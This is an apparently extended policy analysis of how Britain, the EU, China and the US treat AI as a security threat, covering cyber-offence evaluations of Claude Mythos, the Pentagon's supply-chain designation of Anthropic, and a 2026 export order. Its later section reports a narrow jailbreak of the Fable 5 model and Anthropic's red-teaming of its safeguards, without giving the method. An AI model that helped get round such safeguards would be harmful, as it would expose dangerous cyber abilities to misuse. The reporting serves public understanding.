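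Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, argue that the campaign to ban autonomous weapons over-securitised the issue. The campaigners widened their coalition and deepened the public's sense of danger, partly with images from science fiction, but to do this they had to simplify a very complicated class of weapons. Landmines already explode without a human decision, and some missile defences already fire by themselves, so it was hard to say exactly what the ban would cover. Governments that disliked a ban could dismiss it as a fear of the Terminator. Solovyeva and Hynek don't dispute the campaign's moral aims, but recommend a more technical debate with a less ambitious goal.

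One survey suggests that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" had little effect on public opinion. In the survey, described on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, 500 Americans answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots". Most people in both groups opposed the weapons, and the wording made almost no difference. The result does not establish how diplomats reacted to the name.

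A simpler explanation, from Sears's theory, is that the main military powers wanted autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which other countries adopted without them. A ban on autonomous weapons would achieve much less without those three, which are among the states best able to build them. The same is true of the largest AI models, so an agreement to restrain them would need the participation of the governments most tempted to race.

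## Britain, the European Union and China: similar warnings, different powers

Officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing all say that AI must be safe and its risks managed, but they have built very different controls. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) looks for an explanation by measuring which words tend to appear near one another in official texts.

### What "safety" means in three places

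The texts date from 2023 to 2025 and include the European Union's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Guo and Zhang worked in four steps:

1. They joined set phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, and used software to divide the Chinese sentences into words.
2. They slid a window 15 terms wide along each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together.
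3. They scored each pair by how much more often its terms appeared together than chance would predict. A pair that always appears together scores 1, and a pair that does so only as often as chance predicts scores 0.
4. They drew a network of the associated terms, then measured which had the most links and which had links to other well-connected terms.

In the European texts, "high risk" had the most links to other terms, and "safety" was most closely associated with "health" (0.52). The best-connected terms came from product certification, such as "conformity assessment". In the American texts, "risk" had the most links, and "safety" was associated with "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In the Chinese texts it was associated with "stability" (0.24), and the best-connected terms concerned generated content and its labelling.

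Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb political order. They think international agreement fails because governments are regulating different things under the same name.

The American result is much weaker than it looks. The window moves one term at a time, so each use of a term falls in about 15 windows; "employment", which the texts use 16 times, is in 240. "Robustness" and "reliability" are in only 15 windows each, so the American texts seem to use each word once. The claim that Americans think of safety as an engineering property rests on those two uses. Far more evidence supports the European link with "health", but the AI Act often repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", so the score partly measures a drafting habit.

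The choice of texts also matters, and the study doesn't list them all. The most common American term is "automated system", which a 2022 White House paper on civil rights uses often. None of the 49 American terms in the results concerns exports or foreign rivals, although the chip controls were the strongest power over AI that Washington used in those years. Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitised AI, which their study might have tested. Their description of the three legal systems is still fair, but they could have reached it by reading the laws. That description doesn't show that agreement is impossible, and the United States and China plainly compete over the same chips.

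### Britain's institute

The study leaves out Britain, which has probably the best public assessments of frontier models and very little power over the companies that make them.

In November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a legally non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute at the same time to test models for the government.

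In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on crime and national security, including cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. (The American institute changed its name four months later.) Much of the British institute's earlier work continued, including research on whether people could lose control of AI, a concern at the Bletchley summit.

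### From a test to a minister's letter

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the institute gave the model.

The first kind was a set of short puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to find hidden text. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any of these before April 2025.

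The second, called The Last Ones, was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the researchers estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck in that network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

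The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that it was not yet known whether it would succeed against good defences. The sample was also small, since three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

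In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Chance could easily account for the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement.

By 15 April the results had reached ministers. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, called Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed. They did not mention that the test networks lacked defenders. They also wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, down from eight. The earlier figure had a narrower meaning in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest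 picture yet*, where it described how long a cyber task a model could complete alone, and only for some tasks. (Doubling every eight months means growth of nearly three times a year, and every four months means eight times.)

A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the same finding on to operators of essential services, but described the model as "incrementally more capable". It still called this a clear escalation.

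The lost caveats did little harm because ministers asked companies only for modest steps. They told companies to discuss cyber security at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for official warnings. The institute's researchers had also recommended basic precautions, such as regular software updates, and pointed companies to the same certificate scheme. Ministers asked nothing of Anthropic, whereas two months later the American government put Mythos-class models under an export order.

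### The letter of November 2026

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, went further in a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026). They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They added that nobody had reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much stronger systems.

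Burnham read the conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day, including the words about uncertainty. As a head of government, he was making a securitising move on behalf of humanity, and he presented the assessment with it. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair and asked companies to be open about risks. He also promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Budget had set aside £500 million for testing, AI-powered defences and the protection of public services.

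A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Burnham told MPs that its speed suggested the use of AI, and that officials had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months. But investigators had not established who was responsible, and he gave no breakdown of the reports, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised". This fits Balzacq's account, although the attack and the letter came so close together that nobody can separate their effects.

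Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, repeated the warning in December. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026) reports that she wanted independent evaluators to see models before release and called for cooperation with China, even though she regards it as a security risk. Bigo's theory suggests that an intelligence chief would ask for tools of her own.

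### What British law allows

The institute is a research organisation inside a government department. No statute gives it a right to see a model, so it tests only what companies agree to show it, and it cannot order a company to change or withhold a model. The Trump administration temporarily prevented testing bodies outside the United States from seeing new American models, but British testing had resumed by 12 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

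The voluntary arrangement is defensible because companies may show more to scientists who cannot punish them, and a legal right would be hard to enforce against a laboratory in California. But Britain could make openness a condition of doing business in the country, as the head of one data company suggests in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

By early December 2026 the British government had no frontier AI bill. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

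A week later the government did propose a power, in a late amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill mainly requires essential services, data centres and some IT firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the AI amendment as a way to learn how incidents happen, with the details left to later regulations.

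Commentators disagree about how broad the clause is. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it gives very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, argues in *Cyber security* that the clause is too narrow, because it applies only after an incident in which someone lost "oversight or control" of an agent. Both could be right if few incidents trigger the clause but it then grants wide powers. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. On the scale, the clause would be step 2, a reporting duty, with some inspection added.

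In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed putting the institute's role into law, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers also called for an emergency power, or "kill switch", to shut down dangerous systems. The government refused, arguing that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by a software executive, argues that large companies run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them all down to stop one could do more damage than the incident.

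These are decent arguments against the proposal, and governments rarely turn down an emergency power that legislators offer. But the government gave up less than it might seem, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include the loss of communications or money supplies. Ministers did not use this power even for Covid-19.

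The most drastic proposal, a bill from the backbench MP Alex Sobel, would ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" the authorities. Testing a finished system against that definition would be unsafe, so the bill would also restrict "precursors", and most of its practical effect would depend on what ministers counted as a precursor. Parliament scheduled a debate for 13 November, but bills without government support rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

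### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU has the power that Britain lacks. Its AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a large effect on the European market, either through the models' reach or through the harm they could foreseeably do to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The 25,000 chips that would take 117 days to reach Biden's threshold would pass the EU's in less than 12 days.

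The company must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise it must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them:

- It can demand documents and information from the company.
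- It can evaluate the model itself, or appoint experts to do so, through a software connection or by examining the code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this with a formal alert.
- It can require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market.
- It can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

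An order to withdraw a model would be step 4 on the scale. TechRadar's article correctly says that the Act's list of duties for these companies includes no "red button", but the power to order a withdrawal is fairly close to one, although much slower to use.

The EU's AI Act is still ordinary law. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it three years later, after the European Parliament and the member states had argued over it in public. The Act rests mainly on the EU's authority over its internal market, the usual basis for rules on toys and machinery, and excludes military and national security uses. The Commission doesn't have to establish that there is an emergency before using its powers under the Act. Companies can respond before they are fined and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

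Alarm did affect what the EU's AI Act covers. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Act's preamble mentions loss of human control and models that copy themselves. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy were still trying to replace the binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. On a strict reading of the Copenhagen account, this is normal politics, with experts' warnings as one influence among several. The broader definition that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use could count it as securitisation.

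The Act also has an exception for urgent cases. Unlike most emergency powers, it lets the state loosen safety rules, including for its own police. National authorities may allow a high-risk system into use before its official assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model under its new powers by early December 2026. It may have asked companies for information privately. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so the lack of a case is weak evidence about how willing officials are to act.

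### China's filing system and its origins

Chinese regulators have controlled public AI services more tightly and for longer. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In August 2023 the government extended filing and security assessment to generative AI services, which produce text, images or sound. In practice this is licensing, step 3, though officials call it filing, because a company waits for their acceptance before it launches a chatbot. They had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

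Much of the review concerns a model's answers. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company tests its model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. The first category of forbidden content is anything that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. Other categories cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights.

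Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a human take over when a user talked of suicide. It also required a security assessment for services with a million registered users. These rules address real harms to lonely people and children, and they also put another kind of conversation under the same regulator.

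China's filing system for AI services grew out of earlier rules for online services that could influence the public. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the regulator already required security assessments for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which covered forums, blogs and chat groups. The 2023 AI rules use almost the same phrase to decide who must file. Because filing depends on a service's influence on the public, the rules do not cover a company that trains a very dangerous model and keeps it in the laboratory. This suggests that they were not written out of concern that a model could escape human control.

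This fits Bigo's account better than the Copenhagen one. An agency with powers over online speech applied its existing procedures to a new source of speech. The study's findings are consistent with this, since the best-connected Chinese terms concern content and labels, though a single set of labelling rules from 2025 may account for many of them.

China's emergency planning is more plausibly a response to AI risk itself. The national emergency plan of February 2025 added AI security to the hazards for which officials must prepare, and that April President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The plan assigns duties to officials, but here too their coercive powers would come from an existing general law, the Emergency Response Law of 2007, revised in 2024.

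### The five questions for the three governments

The three governments would respond differently to the same alarming test result. British scientists would probably find the problem first, but ministers could only ask the company to act. The European Commission could order the company to withdraw the model from the European market, but the procedure might take months. Chinese regulators could stop a public service at once, although their usual tests would be more likely to detect forbidden opinions than an ability to break into computer networks.

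| Question | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assessed the threat? | A government institute, through tests it publishes | Companies first; the Commission and a scientific panel can check | Companies test content to official standards; regulators review |
| What was under threat? | Businesses and public services, then human control of AI | Health, safety, rights and society | Social stability, political order and users |
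| Who had to accept the claim? | The prime minister did; Parliament was still debating powers | The European Parliament and member states | Party leaders and the internet regulator |
| Which power followed, if any? | None over developers by early December 2026; a reporting clause was pending | Information demands, restrictions, recalls and fines | Filing that works as licensing, extended from older controls |
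| What ended it? | There was no new power to end | Nothing; the powers have no expiry date | Nothing; officials keep extending the rules |

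## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

The United States has no law like the EU's that lets officials recall an AI model. But in March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had normally kept for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The department objected to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for two purposes, not to any danger from the model itself.

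### The "any lawful use" memorandum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

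The usage policy for Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them.

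In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. In one of its headings, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

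Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon argued that officials who answer to the president and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception to its limits. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026)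 accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objects to a supplier that the military depends on keeping control over lawful uses.

Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not anticipate. For instance, an agency can buy location records from a data broker without a warrant. AI could combine millions of these records into a profile of each person, which would once have taken more analysts than any government employed.

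The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Associated Press. A promise to stay within the law may not be enough, because what it permits depends on who interprets the law. The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records was treated as lawful for nine years before an appeals court ruled against it, and a contract for "any lawful use" would presumably have covered it.

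Anthropic had a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance, since a manufacturer knows better than its customers how its product fails. It has no such expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit, and nobody elected it to decide. Congress had not set the rules for military AI, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that it should do so instead of leaving them to either side.

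### The ultimatum of February

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

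Amodei answered on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), a law firm's note to contractors, pointed out that Trump and Hegseth had acted through social media posts and that neither had cited a legal authority.

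The government's personnel office complied that day by blocking Claude, and the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies followed within a week.

### What Title I could have compelled

*Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, excerpts an article by Rozenshtein analysing the threat to use the Act. Biden had used Title VII only to demand information, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to compel supply under Title I. Rozenshtein called this "an enormous escalation" and distinguished two demands the government might make.

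The government could demand Claude as it stood, without the contractual limits. Rozenshtein considers the law on this unsettled, because the answer depends on how the demand is described. The government could argue that it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold. Anthropic could argue that a model with no limits on its use was a different service, or that the terms were unreasonable.

The government could also demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions learned in training, but this would be harder to justify. Lawyers told AP that a company can resist a Title I order for something it does not already produce, and a retrained Claude would not yet exist. Anthropic might also have argued that the government was compelling speech, since Judge Patel had treated source code as speech in Bernstein's case. That argument is less certain because a model's weights are much further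 from anything a person writes.

The first demand might have led to the second. Training makes Claude refuse some requests whatever the contract allows, so even without contractual limits it might not have done what officials wanted.

Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that nobody had ever used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considered unsafe. Rozenshtein's analysis is a little less favourable to Anthropic, because Biden's order makes it harder to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. No court had to decide the question, and by 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman was threatening only to end the partnership and apply the supply chain label.

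The two threats seem to contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is essential and the other that Anthropic is a danger. A government can reasonably want to compel a supplier it needs while looking for one it trusts more, but it is much harder to see why it would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying its weapons systems.

### What the supply chain label covers

The Pentagon used two laws. The first, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a global electronics industry had exposed military systems to attack. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, secretly add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it. To reduce this risk, the defense secretary may exclude a supplier from such systems, which include those used for intelligence and for commanding forces. He must first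 consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.

Section 3252 does not let the secretary bar a company from other agencies or stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with it. Hegseth's post therefore went much further than the law he later cited. The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower and excluded it only from contracts involving national security systems. A second notice relied on section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

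The threat assessment was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Michael wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also feared that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and might contain hidden biases.

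The government stopped relying on the first claim during the lawsuit, after Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Hidden biases are a more serious worry, because testing may not find them all, but they could exist in any company's model. Michael also wrote that the risk had risen because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He emailed Amodei about their draft contract on 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

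Both the label and Hegseth's wider ban belong at step 4 of the scale, an order against a firm.

### Two courts and opposite rulings

Challenges under the two laws go to different courts (Mayer Brown 2026), so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

Lin ruled first, in California, temporarily blocking the section 3252 designation and the wider ban on 26 March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it.

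On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The United States was at war with Iran. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

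On 27 August Lin decided the California case largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 did not authorise the designation. The evidence she cited included the threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's email, and the government's continuing talks about using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

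On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

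The statutes explain part of the difference. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713 also covers someone who might "otherwise manipulate" one. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so a company's good intentions make no difference. The majority said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. But the statutes do not explain why the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, which Lin had accepted on much the same facts.

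Anthropic argues that this reading could make almost every government contractor a supply chain risk. That is somewhat overstated, since the secretary must still find a danger to national security and explain why milder measures would not be enough. But these conditions give a company little protection if judges defer to him on both points.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon can exclude Claude and forbid contractors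 to use it in defence work, but other agencies can buy it.

The designation has not crippled the company. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. That partly supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the financial risk was contained, although Lin's orders had blocked the most damaging part of the ban since March. The day after trading began, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because it would not allow uses such as weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" This is a fair question about whether Anthropic suits the Pentagon as a supplier, but a poor supplier is not necessarily a security threat. The limits he described were also broader than the two in the court record.

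### A security power against a company that set limits

The government acted against Anthropic in February and March 2026 because the company restricted the military's use of its models. The export order it placed on two Anthropic models in June was a response to their capabilities. The closest precedent for the earlier actions is the loss of Oppenheimer's security clearance. In both cases, officials applied a rule meant for hostile agents to Americans who had disagreed with them about policy.

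Floyd's test is whether the threat was the real reason for the action. Lin's findings imply that it was not, and the timing supports her, because the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. The best contrary evidence is that the military depended on Claude and kept using it in the war with Iran after the ban. That dependence gave the Pentagon grounds to worry about Anthropic's conditions, even if its officials were also angry.

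Warnings about AI's power do not seem to have prompted the ban. In their posts, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and left-wing politics but mentioned no danger from AI itself. Altman had signed the same extinction statement as Amodei in 2023, yet OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

The warnings may have helped the government more in court. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. AI developers have said similar things for years, and Amodei had used Claude's unreliability as an argument against autonomous weapons. The two judges suggested that the model's unpredictability and opacity were a reason to defer to Hegseth. Lin drew the opposite conclusion,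 reasoning that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

In November the America First Policy Institute urged the full court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's statements about threats from frontier models (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). This shows that a developer's warnings can help defend a power used against it, but it is not evidence that the warnings caused the designation, which came eight months earlier.

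The Pentagon's official record also contains Amodei's January essay, which warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on what democracies do with AI. The essay could have alarmed officials about the technology, or simply annoyed them. Emails or drafts from before 27 February might point to alarm if they cited Claude's power as a reason to act. A comparison with how the Pentagon treats suppliers of ordinary software or satellite images that refuse a particular use would also help. If it simply finds another supplier, fear of AI becomes a more plausible part of the explanation, but so does anger at Anthropic's publicity.

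## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models and the review of new models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Officials were worried about what the models could do, whereas the Pentagon had acted against the company in March because of its contract terms. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement after 18 days and has not published the evidence for it.

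### From the April warning to the launch

Anthropic itself gave the first warning when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, saying that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. British government tests broadly supported the claim. The US government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations by May, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

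On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and a version for the general public, Fable 5. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Fable 5 would not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic passed to a different model. These safeguards mattered because anyone who got round them might gain access to the kind of abilities that Anthropic had in April thought too dangerous for general release.

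A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said that every model on the market was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

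### Amazon's report

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, recounts that a researcher at Amazon then reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models, so it stood to lose from a ban. That makes the report more likely to have been sincere, but it doesn't show how serious the fault was.

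The two sides disagree about what came next. David Sacks, who had been the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. According to the company, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

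A security researcher who had seen the findings agreed with Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes her saying the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Her opinion is probably the best independent evidence available, but it is one person's reading of a document that nobody else can check. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, so two honest experts could read the same exchange and disagree about the danger.

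Officials may have had another reason for the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cites a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. Such a fear would explain why the government restricted foreigners when it could have demanded a repair. But export law applies only to foreign people and places, so any order under it would have looked much the same, whatever the motive.

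### The letter of 12 June

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg saw a copy, and Business Standard carried its report. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group suing for records about the government's AI reviews, gives the deadline as ninety minutes in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

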